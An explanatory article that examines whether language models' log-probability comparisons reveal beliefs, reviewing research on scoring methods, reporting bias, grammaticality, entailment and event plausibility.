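# Do Log-Probabilities Show What a Language Model Believes?

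## What is a log-probability comparison, and why read it as a belief?

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. To find out what a model has learned about the world, researchers often examine these estimates directly. They take two sentences, one true and one false, compute how probable each is according to the model, and treat the more probable one as the model's choice. The calculation uses logarithms, so the method is called log-probability comparison. Papers then often describe the result in mental terms, saying that the model "knows" the fact, "believes" it, or has a certain confidence in it.

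Researchers disagree about whether log-probability comparisons can be read as beliefs. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, defend the measure as a guide to which of two events is more typical. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, reject it as a source of probabilities about the world because it confuses what people say with what is true. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because typicality and truth are different properties.

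### From tokens to a score

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given any sequence of tokens, the model outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. These probabilities sum to 1 and are called the next-token distribution. During training, the model predicts token after token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that followed.

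A sentence has many tokens, and the chain rule of probability joins their separate probabilities into one. The probability of a string is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the log-probability of the string:

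$$\log P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The reason for the logarithm is practical. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each. The product of these probabilities is about 0.000014, and its natural logarithm is −11.16. With longer or less predictable strings, the product soon becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero, while the logarithm remains manageable. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean the string is more probable.

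Here is the whole calculation for two sentences, with invented probabilities and without the full stop.

| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| capital | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| of | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| France | 0.03 | −3.51 |
| is | 0.3 | −1.20 |
| Paris | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| *or* Lyon | 0.003 | −5.81 |
| **Sum with Paris** | | **−14.94** |
| **Sum with Lyon** | | **−20.24** |

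The difference is 5.30, and e^5.30 is about 200, so the model makes the Paris sentence about 200 times as probable as the Lyon sentence. Both sentences are very unlikely as pieces of text. The Paris sentence has a probability of about three in ten million, mainly because few texts begin with "The capital of France". But both sentences share those opening tokens, which cancel in the subtraction, so the difference depends only on the probabilities of "Paris" (0.6) and "Lyon" (0.003).

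The odds can be converted into a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Odds of 200 to 1 correspond to 0.995. But the model gave "Paris" a probability of only 0.6, and most of the rest went to words like "a" or "home", which begin sentences that are compatible with Paris being the capital. The same distribution therefore gives two candidate credences, 0.6 and 0.995, and so far we have no reason to accept either. More generally, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) note in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* that a raw next-token probability measures how the total divides among competing continuations. In their example, the small model SmolLM2-135M gives "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and about 0.00003 after "A computer is an". The correct statement gets only half a percent because, on their estimate, some fifty other words would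 fit as well. Taken alone, that figure looks like near-certain rejection, but the ratio between the two contexts, about 170, favors the correct statement.

### Four kinds of comparison

Researchers set up the comparison in four common ways, which differ in the text they score.

| Comparison | Text that comes first | Strings scored |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | none | "The capital of France is Paris" / "The capital of France is Lyon" |
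| Answers after a question | "What is the capital of France? Answer:" | "Paris" / "Lyon" |
| Multiple-choice letters | the question, "A. Lyon", "B. Paris", "Answer:" | "A" / "B" |
| Truth tokens | "The capital of France is Lyon. True or false?" | "True" / "False" |

Whole-sentence scoring usually relies on minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in the feature under test. Kauf and colleagues compare "The nanny tutored the boy" with "The boy tutored the nanny", which uses the same words but swaps the roles. The 2024 test *Elements of World Knowledge* (EWoK) instead keeps the final sentence fixed, varies the sentence before it, and checks whether the fitting context makes the ending more probable.

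Scoring an answer after a question gives the answer probability, P(a|q). Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who maintain a widely used evaluation program, describe the procedure in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). The program runs the question and each answer through the model together, adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, and picks the answer with the highest total. The method is still used, for example in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), on higher-level mathematics questions with three options each. The order of the options cannot affect the result, because each option enters the model without the others. Order can matter when the model chooses a letter instead, because the prompt then lists all the options.

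Comparisons that use truth tokens, such as "True" and "False", are the furthest removed from the original sentence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced a score called P(True). The model proposes an answer, the researchers ask it whether that answer is correct, and they record the probability of the token "True". Some later work uses only the scores of "True" and "False". *OrLog* (2026), a system for answering complex queries, converts these two scores into a number between 0 and 1 and treats it as an estimate of plausibility, not a strict probability.

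These methods can disagree about the same fact. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (November 2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, scored eight small models on identical questions, once by answer string and once by letter. On a test with two answer options, SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% by letter when the correct answer was listed first and 0.5% when it was listed second. By answer string, it scored 47.6%. Scoring by letter had measured almost nothing except the model's preference for the first option. On a test of social bias, Llama-3.2-1B chose "unknown", the right answer to deliberately ambiguous questions, 0.6% of the time by answer string and 47.8% by letter.

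All eight models have fewer than two billion parameters, and such models often cannot handle the lettered format. Larger models' results also depend on the scoring method, though the figures here are from 2023 models and are now dated. Biderman and colleagues found that Mixtral-8x7B answered 56.7% of a set of hard science questions correctly when scored by answer string and 81.3% when scored by letter, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%. No method is a safe default. In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested models on irony, metaphor and other non-literal language, and found that the best method for one OpenAI model varied with the phenomenon. Anyone who takes two of these scores as measures of a single belief needs evidence beyond the scores to explain which one is right when they conflict.

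### Probable, plausible, true, believed

Part of the trouble is that "the model prefers this sentence" can mean several things.

A sentence can be probable as text, meaning that people are likely to write it. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that a good model should assign a higher probability to "He went to the store" than to "Cordelia went to the store", because pronouns are common and the name Cordelia is rare. This difference in probability is not evidence about who went to the store.

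Plausibility is how typical or expected a described event is, whether or not it happened. "The actor won the award" is more plausible than "The actor won the battle". People who rated such sentences for one dataset answered questions like "How common is it for an actor to win an award?" The sentences don't refer to a particular actor, so there is no fact that makes them true or false.

A model can give a true and a false completion the same log-probability. In a 2019 test, BERT-large had to fill in the missing birthplace in a sentence about the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti. It gave "Rome" and "Florence" a log-probability of −1.8 each. Both are plausible birthplaces for an Italian composer, but Conti was born in Florence.

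A model's belief would be a state of the model, and it could be false. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who ascribe credences to language models mostly mean it literally. They find it plausible that such credences exist but consider the evidence inconclusive. Philosophical accounts of belief usually require more than a number, for instance that a belief fit with the believer's other beliefs. The comparison does match a modest definition in *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024), by which a model believes a proposition if it assigns the proposition high confidence relative to the alternatives. Fierro and colleagues add that output probability alone is not enough, because most models give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence.

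A log-probability measures the first of these properties, how probable a string is as text. The others must be inferred from it, and each inference can fail separately. For instance, writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow, so text is a skewed record of even ordinary facts.

### The case for the inference

The best reason to read log-probabilities as beliefs is that predicting text well requires information about the world. Keeling and Street list some blanks that a model has to fill during training: the country whose capital is Paris, the remaining product of a chemical reaction, the position of B if A is behind it. Kauf and colleagues describe the same process for typical events. If "actor" appears near "award" more often than near "battle" in the training text, a model can learn that actors are more likely to win awards than battles. If a model reliably ranks the right word highest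 across thousands of such blanks, the information has to be somewhere in its parameters.

This strongly supports the claim that models contain knowledge in a loose sense, but gives much weaker support to conclusions about any single pair of sentences. Training improves prediction on average over an enormous body of text, and a model can improve a good deal by learning which words often appear together, whether or not the resulting sentences are true.

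A second reason is that log-probabilities can be measured without the model having to produce an answer. Every string has a probability under the model, including strings the model would never produce. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, observe that a prompt tests both whether the model represents something and whether it can report what it represents. Hu and colleagues imagine a model that never met the word "grammatical" in training. It could have learned the same grammar as any other model and still be unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical. The measure therefore suits base models, which have learned only to continue text and may not answer questions at all. The advantage is greatest when comparing whole sentences. It is much smaller when comparing answer letters or truth tokens, because the model has to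 cope with a question format before its knowledge can show.

The method requires access to the probabilities, which companies have been restricting. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI stopped supplying log-probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that by late 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek showed only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, and only along text the model had generated. That is often enough to compare "True" with "False", but it doesn't let users score a sentence of their own. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* therefore uses log-probabilities for models whose parameters are public and generated answers for closed models.

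### How the practice became standard

The habit of saying that a model "knows" whatever it ranks first owes much to one test. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) sought a replacement for databases that store facts as triples, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Extracting these triples from text takes several programs run in sequence, and errors accumulate from one to the next. A language model needs no fixed list of relations and no human annotation, so they proposed querying the model instead.

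Their test, LAMA (for "language model analysis"), turns each triple into a sentence with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and ranks about 21,000 candidate words by the probability the model gives them in the blank. They defined a model as knowing a fact if it can predict the missing word. Only single-token answers counted. The test is similar to answer scoring, but each answer is one token and is compared with thousands of alternatives instead of one.

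BERT-large, a 2018 model from Google that fills blanks using the words on both sides, did best. On the largest set, about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, it ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time, while a conventional extraction system given generous help reached 33.8%. On one-to-one relations such as "capital of", BERT-large scored 74.5%. But a baseline that gave the same answers for every subject of a relation could reach 22.0% on the full set, so a good part of the overall score required no knowledge of the particular subject.

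Petroni and colleagues regarded their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, because another wording of the sentence might have produced the right word. They also warned that BERT might have learned its answers from words that occur together, without "understanding" the sentences that state the facts. If a right answer can come from association alone, the scores can overstate what a model knows as well as understate it, so they may not be a lower bound.

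Later researchers adopted the definition more widely than the warning. A review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), counts LAMA among the earliest and most widely used tests of its kind. Fierro and colleagues list well over a dozen later studies that follow the same logic, in which a model knows a fact if the fact is true and the model predicted it. Newer models read only from left to right, and *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) notes that fill-in-the-blank items can understate what they recall, so later tests used questions instead.

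Within two months of the original paper, *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) added "not" to LAMA's sentences, or put a misleading word in front of them, to see whether the predictions changed as they should. Rewording alone can also change a model's answer. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. LAMA's definition requires only one correct completion, so this model would count as knowing the capital of Germany if researchers tested the first sentence, but not if they tested only the second.

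## What besides truth makes a sentence probable?

A sentence's probability depends partly on its wording, whether it is grammatical, and how often people bring up its subject. A model that completes one wording with Berlin and another with Hamburg is responding to something besides the facts about Germany. When linguists want to know what a model has learned about grammar, they separate these influences by comparing two sentences with the same meaning. This method doesn't work for comparing a true sentence with a false one, because their meanings differ.

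### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues start from how text comes about. A writer has a message in mind and puts it into words, usually correctly but sometimes with an error. The reader sees only the string. Its probability therefore adds up all the ways in which it could have arisen:

$$P(s)=\sum_{m,\,g}P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

Here *m* is a message, and *g* is 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if not. P(m) is the probability that a writer wants to convey *m*, P(g|m) is the probability of that value of *g* when the writer conveys *m*, and P(s|m,g) is the probability that the writer then produces the string *s*.

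Two assumptions make the sum manageable. Each message has exactly one correct wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as two messages. Errors are rare, with probability ε, and they usually produce a string close to the correct one. If a writer can go wrong in K ways, each particular slip has a probability of about ε/K. For a correct sentence s, and a string s′ that is one slip away from it, this gives approximately:

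$$\log P(s)\approx\log P(m)\qquad\qquad \log P(s')\approx\log P(m)+\log\frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

If two sentences express the same message but one contains a grammatical error, subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels the probability of the message. The difference depends only on how rare the error is, which justifies testing grammar with minimal pairs.

The paper illustrates the point with eight strings, formed by choosing "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. But people write about one moon far more often than about several, so an ungrammatical string about one moon can be more probable than a grammatical string about several. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the message of "The moon emerges" has a probability of one in a million, that of "The moons emerge" one in ten billion,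 and a grammatical slip one in a thousand. "The moon emerge" then has a probability of about one in a billion, ten times that of "The moons emerge". GPT-2, a language model from 2019, also gives "The moon emerge" the higher probability.

The two strings differ by only one letter, but similar wording does not guarantee a fair comparison. Someone who writes "The moon emerge" most likely meant "The moon emerges", so it should be compared with that sentence.

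### Why no threshold separates good sentences from bad

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from this framework and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used two base models for each language. The largest model was Llama-3-70B, released in 2024.

The framework predicts that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair are correlated, because both depend on the same message. If grammar alone determined probability, every ungrammatical sentence would have a probability near zero. The data showed a strong correlation, and it was weaker for pairs whose sentences differed more in meaning, as the framework also predicts.

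The framework also predicts that pairs with a larger difference in human ratings will tend to have a larger difference in log-probability. Native speakers rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale, and the prediction held in both languages. The correlation should also be weaker when the two sentences differ more in meaning. It was in English, but the Chinese data showed no clear pattern. The Chinese set was small, at 213 pairs before filtering, and its pairs varied less in meaning.

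The remaining prediction concerns sentences that do not come in pairs. Take a correct sentence with message m₁ and an unrelated faulty one, a single slip away from the correct wording of m₂. The correct sentence is the more probable one only if

$$\log P(m_1)-\log P(m_2)>\log\epsilon-\log K$$

The right-hand side is negative, which gives the correct sentence an advantage. If the probability of a slip is one in a thousand, that advantage is a factor of a thousand. Messages differ in probability by far more than that, so a faulty sentence about something ordinary will often be more probable than a correct sentence about something unusual. Length alone rules out a threshold that perfectly separates correct sentences from faulty ones. Correct sentences can be arbitrarily long, and their probability shrinks toward zero as they grow. Every faulty string has some probability above zero, so infinitely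 many correct sentences are less probable than any given faulty one.

Hu and colleagues pooled the English sentences and measured how often a randomly drawn correct sentence scored higher than a randomly drawn faulty one. Guessing would give 50%. None of five scoring formulas got above 75%, and raw log-probability did worse than the formulas that average over length. The same models did better within pairs, where the messages are matched, but they still gave the correct sentence the higher score only about 80% of the time.

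### Can a low probability diagnose an error?

In 2024, Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther argued that probability does not reveal grammatical knowledge, because no single cut-off separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They expected such a cut-off because people can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without seeing a correct version beside it. Hu and colleagues, in a journal paper published in January 2026, reply that their framework predicts overlapping probabilities even for a model that has learned the grammar. They add that a fair test has to suit whatever is being tested.

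Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) challenged the pairs themselves in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. They changed the last words of each of 50 ordinary sentences in four ways and measured how far the log-probability fell in eight models.

| Type of change | "John was craving a glass of cold water" becomes |
|---|---|
| Less frequent phrase | "... cold beer" |
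| Grammatical error | "... water cold" |
| Odd in practice | "... cold tears" |
| Odd in meaning | "... cold laptops" |

Leivada and colleagues reasoned that if probability were a specific sign of grammaticality, the grammatical error should lower it the most. In all eight models, phrases like "cold laptops" lowered it significantly more than the error did. Phrases like "cold tears" lowered it about as much as the error in seven models, and more in the eighth. The less frequent phrases made no significant difference. The models included Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, from the end of 2025, so the result is not confined to old systems. Leivada and colleagues compare the usual method to judging from diners' faces whether a dish has too much salt. A disgusted face might equally mean too much oregano, so the method works only when salt is the only thing wrong with the food.

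The result is a good argument against treating low probability as a sign of bad grammar, but a weak one against the framework, which predicts the same result. "Water cold" keeps the message and adds one error, whereas "cold laptops" replaces the message with one almost nobody would want to convey. Leivada and colleagues acknowledge that the newer framework gives the message a role, and describe this as toning down an earlier claim.

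Researchers disagree about how to interpret a pair of sentences in which a linguist has deliberately changed only the grammar. Hu and colleagues take a preference for the correct sentence as evidence of grammatical knowledge. Leivada and colleagues think it may show only that the faulty string looks unlike the training text. They recommend adding other methods, such as probes of a model's internal activations, because the log-probabilities would be the same either way. Their experiment covers one kind of error, an adjective placed after its noun. That order is normal in Spanish, and the models had seen other languages in training, so the error may have lowered the sentence's probability less than a violation specific to English would have.

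### From grammar to truth

Hu and colleagues' equation can be extended to truth, although they make no claim about it. "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Lyon" are both grammatical, so the log-probability of each is roughly log P(m) for its own message. The entire difference between them therefore comes from the messages, whereas the sentences in a grammar pair share a message, which cancels and leaves only the error.

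P(m) is the probability that someone says m, not the probability that m is true. The two are related because people mostly try to say true things, but people also choose which true things to mention. If nobody ever said anything false, P(m) would be the probability that m is true multiplied by the rate at which people mention m when it is true.

Take an office elevator that a model "believes" to be working, with a credence of 0.95. People hardly ever remark on a working elevator, but they often complain about a broken one. With invented rates:

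| | "The elevator is working" | "The elevator is broken" |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Rate of mention when true | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Probability that someone says it | 0.00095 | 0.0025 |

The disbelieved sentence is 2.6 times as probable as the believed one. If we rescaled the two utterance probabilities to sum to 1 and read them as credences, the model's credence in "working" would appear to be only 0.28.

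The original credence, c, can be recovered by multiplying the odds of the two utterances by the inverse ratio of the mention rates, r:

$$\frac{c}{1-c}=\frac{P(\text{say "working"})}{P(\text{say "broken"})}\times\frac{r_{\text{broken}}}{r_{\text{working}}}=0.38\times 50=19$$

Odds of 19 to 1 correspond to a credence of 0.95. Calculating this credence requires the ratio of the mention rates, 50, which can't be worked out from the two log-probabilities alone. A second model, with a credence of 0.28, would give each sentence exactly the same probability as the first if it expected people to mention either state of the elevator at a rate of 0.00345. We could not tell the two models apart by measuring those probabilities more precisely.

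By the formula, the believed sentence gets the higher probability only if the odds in its favor exceed the ratio of the other sentence's mention rate to its own. For the elevator, this requires odds above 50 to 1, or a credence of more than 0.98. When the two rates are about equal, the comparison gets the order right at any credence. This is probably close to true for capital cities, since if Lyon were the capital, people would presumably say so about as often as they now say it of Paris. The comparison is most likely to mislead when one sentence describes the normal state of things and the other describes an exception.

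The correction is less accurate when people also make false statements. Suppose people sometimes call a working elevator broken, at a rate of 0.002. The probability of "The elevator is broken" rises to 0.0044, and the formula now gives a credence of 0.92 instead of 0.95. This error is small, but it would be much larger for a popular myth, because people repeat it often. How often real models prefer the false sentence has to be measured.

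### People leave the obvious unsaid

Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often something is true and how often people mention it. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues measured it for colors in *The World of an Octopus* (2021). They asked online workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colors, and compared the answers with counts from large collections of text. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" appears about 4.3 times as often as "yellow banana". People mention a color more often when the reader couldn't guess it. A color word came before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical color, such as carrots and spinach, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that come in any color, such as shirts and cars.

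Paik and colleagues then used GPT-2's log-probabilities to score sentences such as "Most bananas are ..." completed with each of the eleven colors. Even when they tried several templates and kept the best result for each object, GPT-2 was right only 40.4% of the time for objects with one typical color. Choosing the color that most often precedes the noun in Google's books was right 43.9% of the time. Averaged over the three model families they tested, the models' color rankings for these objects correlated more closely with the text counts (0.63) than with the workers' judgments (0.40).

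Larger models did much better. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 and Google's PaLM on the same objects, using a sentence that began "It is known that most bananas have the color". On objects with one typical color, the largest GPT-3 scored 71.2%, and 82.3% when the prompt included five solved examples. The same number of examples raised the largest PaLM's score from 53.0% to 80.8%. As the models grew, their answers moved closer to people's judgments, while their agreement with the text counts leveled off or fell. These models are also old now, but the improvement contradicts the idea that a model trained only on text must reproduce the crudest statistics of that text.

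The wording of the prompt probably explains part of the improvement. A book that mentions a green banana is describing one banana, not implying that bananas are usually green. But after "It is known that most bananas", a writer is stating what is typical, so the exception is no longer mentioned more often. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned how words like "most" affect which color follows. Such a model is better at predicting the typical color when the context calls for it, but reporting bias remains in other contexts. A perfect model of the text in those books would still assign a higher probability to "green banana" than to "yellow banana", because people wrote it more often.

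### Can an ideal model reveal what follows from what?

If speakers' habits distort the probabilities, an exact description of those habits might let us undo the distortion. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved a result of this kind about entailment. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every situation in which x is true. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

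The simplest version assumes that speakers choose uniformly at random among the sentences they believe. If xy is the text in which y follows x, then x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx). A speaker who believes x can say x twice, but can say x and then y only if they also believe y. Each belief state in which x holds and y doesn't therefore adds to p(xx) but not to p(xy), so the two probabilities are equal only if no such state exists.

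Real speakers don't choose at random, so the main theorem uses what Merrill and colleagues call Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who described the principles of cooperative conversation. The probability that a Gricean speaker produces a text rises with the information it gives the listener and falls with its cost, for example its length. Such a speaker has little reason to add "I have a cat" after "I have two cats", since the listener already knows it. Adding y after x is then as pointless as saying y twice, and the theorem turns this into a test. With $ marking the end of the text, x entails y if and only if

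$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

The left side is the probability of saying y after x, relative to stopping. The right side is the same quantity when y has just been said, which makes repeating it completely redundant. Long sentences are improbable whether or not they are entailed, and the right side corrects for this. The mention rates in the elevator example had to come from outside the model, but here the information about speakers comes from further probabilities from the same model.

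The theorem needs strong assumptions: speakers say only what they believe and gain nothing from repeating themselves, listeners absorb everything the first time, and the model's probabilities are exactly right. An erratum later added that pairs of nearly contradictory sentences can also pass the test. Even an ideal model would reveal only which sentences follow from which. The situations in the proof are states of the speakers' beliefs, so text by people who sincerely believe the earth is flat would still yield correct entailments.

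Merrill and colleagues also estimated how much text the test would need if researchers simply counted sentences. Testing four-word sentences would require about 10 billion training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had, and testing ten-word sentences would require about ten million times as many. A language model can estimate the probability of text it has never seen, but the test depends on p(yy), the probability of saying the same thing twice in a row. People rarely do this, so training does little to make the estimate accurate. In a simulated language with seven utterances, however, very simple models separated entailed pairs from others better than chance.

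Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the test to real models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-70B, in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* They used four broad collections of sentence pairs labeled for entailment, and scored each pair by subtracting the logarithm of the right side of the equation from the logarithm of the left. In theory, this score should be near zero for entailed pairs and higher for the rest. The score distinguished the two groups well above chance, and more clearly in models that were better at predicting text. But entailed pairs had the higher scores, the opposite of the prediction, even after the researchers removed all contradictions. The direction also varied with the type of sentence. The original prediction worked better for pairs that depended on "and" and "or", such as "I saw James" followed by "I saw James or Olivia".

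Merrill and colleagues suspected that people are more redundant than the theory allows, and looked for redundant sentences in books, news, reviews and other text. Depending on the source, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them. They roughly estimated that Gricean speakers would produce such a sentence less than once in 20,000. Some of these sentences repeated a point for emphasis. For example, a reviewer who complained about a lemon in a beer added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Others summed up a description or stated the conclusion of an argument.

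Allowing for listeners who miss some of what they hear did not explain the reversal. A version of the theory in which an explanation makes its conclusion easier to process might explain it, but that version isn't fully developed. The models could also be responsible, since they tend to copy earlier text and may overestimate how often people repeat a sentence. In either case, the probabilities contain information about entailment, but the theory was wrong about whether higher or lower scores indicate it. The researchers could discover the correct direction only because people had already labeled the pairs.

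## Does the true or possible sentence usually get the higher probability?

When two sentences use the same words and only one describes a possible event, language models nearly always give the possible one the higher probability. They are less consistent when both events are possible but one is unusual, and an impossible sentence can get the higher probability if its words suit the topic better. A simple true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", tends to have a higher probability than a false one, but when the statements contain "not", the false one tends to have the higher probability.

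### Possible, unlikely and impossible events

In *Event Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) tested five base models on sentences about everyday events. They swapped the nouns in sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" to get "The laptop bought the teacher". Both versions contain the same words, so neither can score higher just because its words are more common. In 128 pairs, a living being and an object changed places, which usually made the event impossible. In another 129 pairs, both participants were living beings and the swap only made the event unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny". In a separate set of 395 pairs, only the last noun differed, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle".

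People rated each sentence's plausibility on a seven-point scale. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the plausible version scored higher, for the models and for people's average ratings.

| | Impossible: "The laptop bought the teacher" | Unlikely: "The boy tutored the nanny" | Unlikely: "The actor won the battle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-30B | 97% | 84% | 93% |
| GPT-J | 93% | 75% | 89% |
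| GPT-2 XL | 95% | 74% | 88% |
| RoBERTa-large | 98% | 78% | 91% |
| BERT-large | 95% | 77% | 86% |
| People | 100% | 95% | 99% |

Guessing would give 50%, so all five models had learned a good deal about events. The impossible events were easier partly because they break a rule about the verb. For example, buyers are living beings, and a model can learn this from the words that usually come before "bought", without any information about teachers and laptops. A much simpler program, which measures how well each noun fits its role, identified the possible event 90% of the time, but it performed at chance when both participants were living beings.

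Kauf and colleagues point out that reporting bias may also blur the difference between likely and unlikely events in text, whereas people hardly ever write about impossible events such as laptops buying teachers. Accuracy on the unlikely events rose steadily with model size, and none of these models is newer than 2023, so the gap may have narrowed since.

A sentence's log-probability depends on its wording as well as the event it describes. Kauf and colleagues compared sentences such as "The author finished the novel" with passive versions ("The novel was finished by the author") and near-synonymous versions ("The writer completed the book"). People's ratings correlated at 0.96 between active and passive sentences and at 0.90 between synonymous ones. The models' scores correlated at 0.79 to 0.93 for passives, but at only 0.27 to 0.56 for synonyms.

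The high figures for passives are weaker evidence than they seem, because a sentence and its passive share their nouns and main verb. A rare word lowers both scores whether or not the model has learned anything about the event. Stronger evidence is that the models gave the plausible event the higher probability about as often when both sentences in a pair were passive. They had evidently learned who does what to whom, not just that the subject usually comes first.

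### Log-probabilities compared with prompts

All five of those models were base models. A post-trained model can also answer a direct question about plausibility, and Kauf and colleagues tested in their 2024 paper whether asking works better than scoring whole sentences by log-probability. They used the same kinds of sentences, with base and post-trained versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with seven billion parameters. They tried four prompts, and for three of them they compared the probabilities of the possible replies, such as "Yes" and "No". Most of the experiment therefore compares the log-probabilities of sentences with the log-probabilities of answers to a question about them.

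The results for Mistral on pairs like the nanny and the boy show how much the prompt mattered:

| Method | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of each sentence | 82% | 73% |
| "Which sentence is more plausible?", answer 1 or 2 | 63% | 84% |
| Yes or no for one sentence, with a definition of plausibility | 50% | 50% |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% |
| Yes or no for one sentence, without a definition | 14% | 46% |

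Guessing would score 50% on every row except the last, where it would score 25% because the model had to answer correctly for both sentences in a pair.

Falcon and MPT performed at chance with every prompt, but their log-probabilities favored the plausible sentence in 71% to 79% of these pairs. Across all six models, log-probabilities favored the right sentence in 93% to 97% of pairs with an impossible event and 91% to 93% of pairs like the award and the battle. Post-training usually changed these figures little, and the largest change was Mistral's drop from 82% to 73%. In a further experiment, the preceding sentence also changed the log-probabilities mostly as expected. For example, "She had a little beak" is more plausible after "The girl dressed up as a canary" than after "The girl was cute".

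The paper calls log-probabilities a reliable estimate of plausibility, and the results support this in a limited sense. The method worked for every model without adjustment, but the best score on the hardest pairs, 84%, came from a prompt. Post-trained Mistral could identify the likelier event in some pairs where its log-probabilities favored the less likely one. The prompt failures are also a poor guide to current models, because small models from 2023 often had trouble with the question format.

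### When the impossible sentence wins

In the pairs that tested for impossible events, the possible event was also typical. A model could therefore succeed by giving typical events higher probability, even if it couldn't distinguish unusual events from impossible ones. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) varied possibility and typicality separately, as well as whether the decisive word was related to the topic.

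Michaelov and colleagues tested 40 base models with up to 14 billion parameters, from families such as Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. One of their sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has five endings. "Doctor" is the typical one. "Patient" and "guest" are possible but unlikely, while "medication" and "stamp" are impossible. Of these four, only "patient" and "medication" are related to the topic. Each comparison in English used 154 pairs of sentences, and a model was right about a pair if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability.

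| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Range over 40 models | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 95.5–100% | 100% |
| doctor (typical, related) | medication (related) | 85.8–98.1% | 98.1% |
| patient (unusual, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 87.1–98.7% | 97.4% |
| patient (unusual, related) | medication (related) | 69.0–79.4% | 79.4% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 68.4–84.5% | 79.4% |
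| guest (unusual, unrelated) | medication (related) | 16.8–42.6% | 31.0% |

On pairs like "guest" and "medication", every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability more than half the time. The results in Mandarin were similar. In 57 pairs, one sentence described an unusual event, such as a student hanging a math problem, and the other described an impossible one, such as a student baffling a math problem. The models correctly gave the unusual event the higher probability between 22% and 50% of the time.

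In the English example, the result depends mainly on how probable "guest" and "medication" are after a phrase about curing a disease. Texts about cures mention medication often and guests rarely. For the possible sentence to get the higher probability, the model must favor words for living beings after "discovered by the" strongly enough to outweigh this difference.

Larger models were no better at this. Gemma 2 9B was right in 16.8% of the hardest English pairs, compared with 41.3% for the older Gemma 7B. Michaelov and colleagues also tested copies of the Pythia models saved at many stages of training. The largest, with 12 billion parameters, was right in 36.8% of the hardest pairs early in training and 29.0% at the end. Over the same period, the share of pairs in which it preferred a typical ending such as "doctor" to a possible but unusual one such as "patient" rose from 60.6% to 77.4%.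 Training had taught it more about what is typical and related, and in the hardest pairs these cues favor the wrong sentence.

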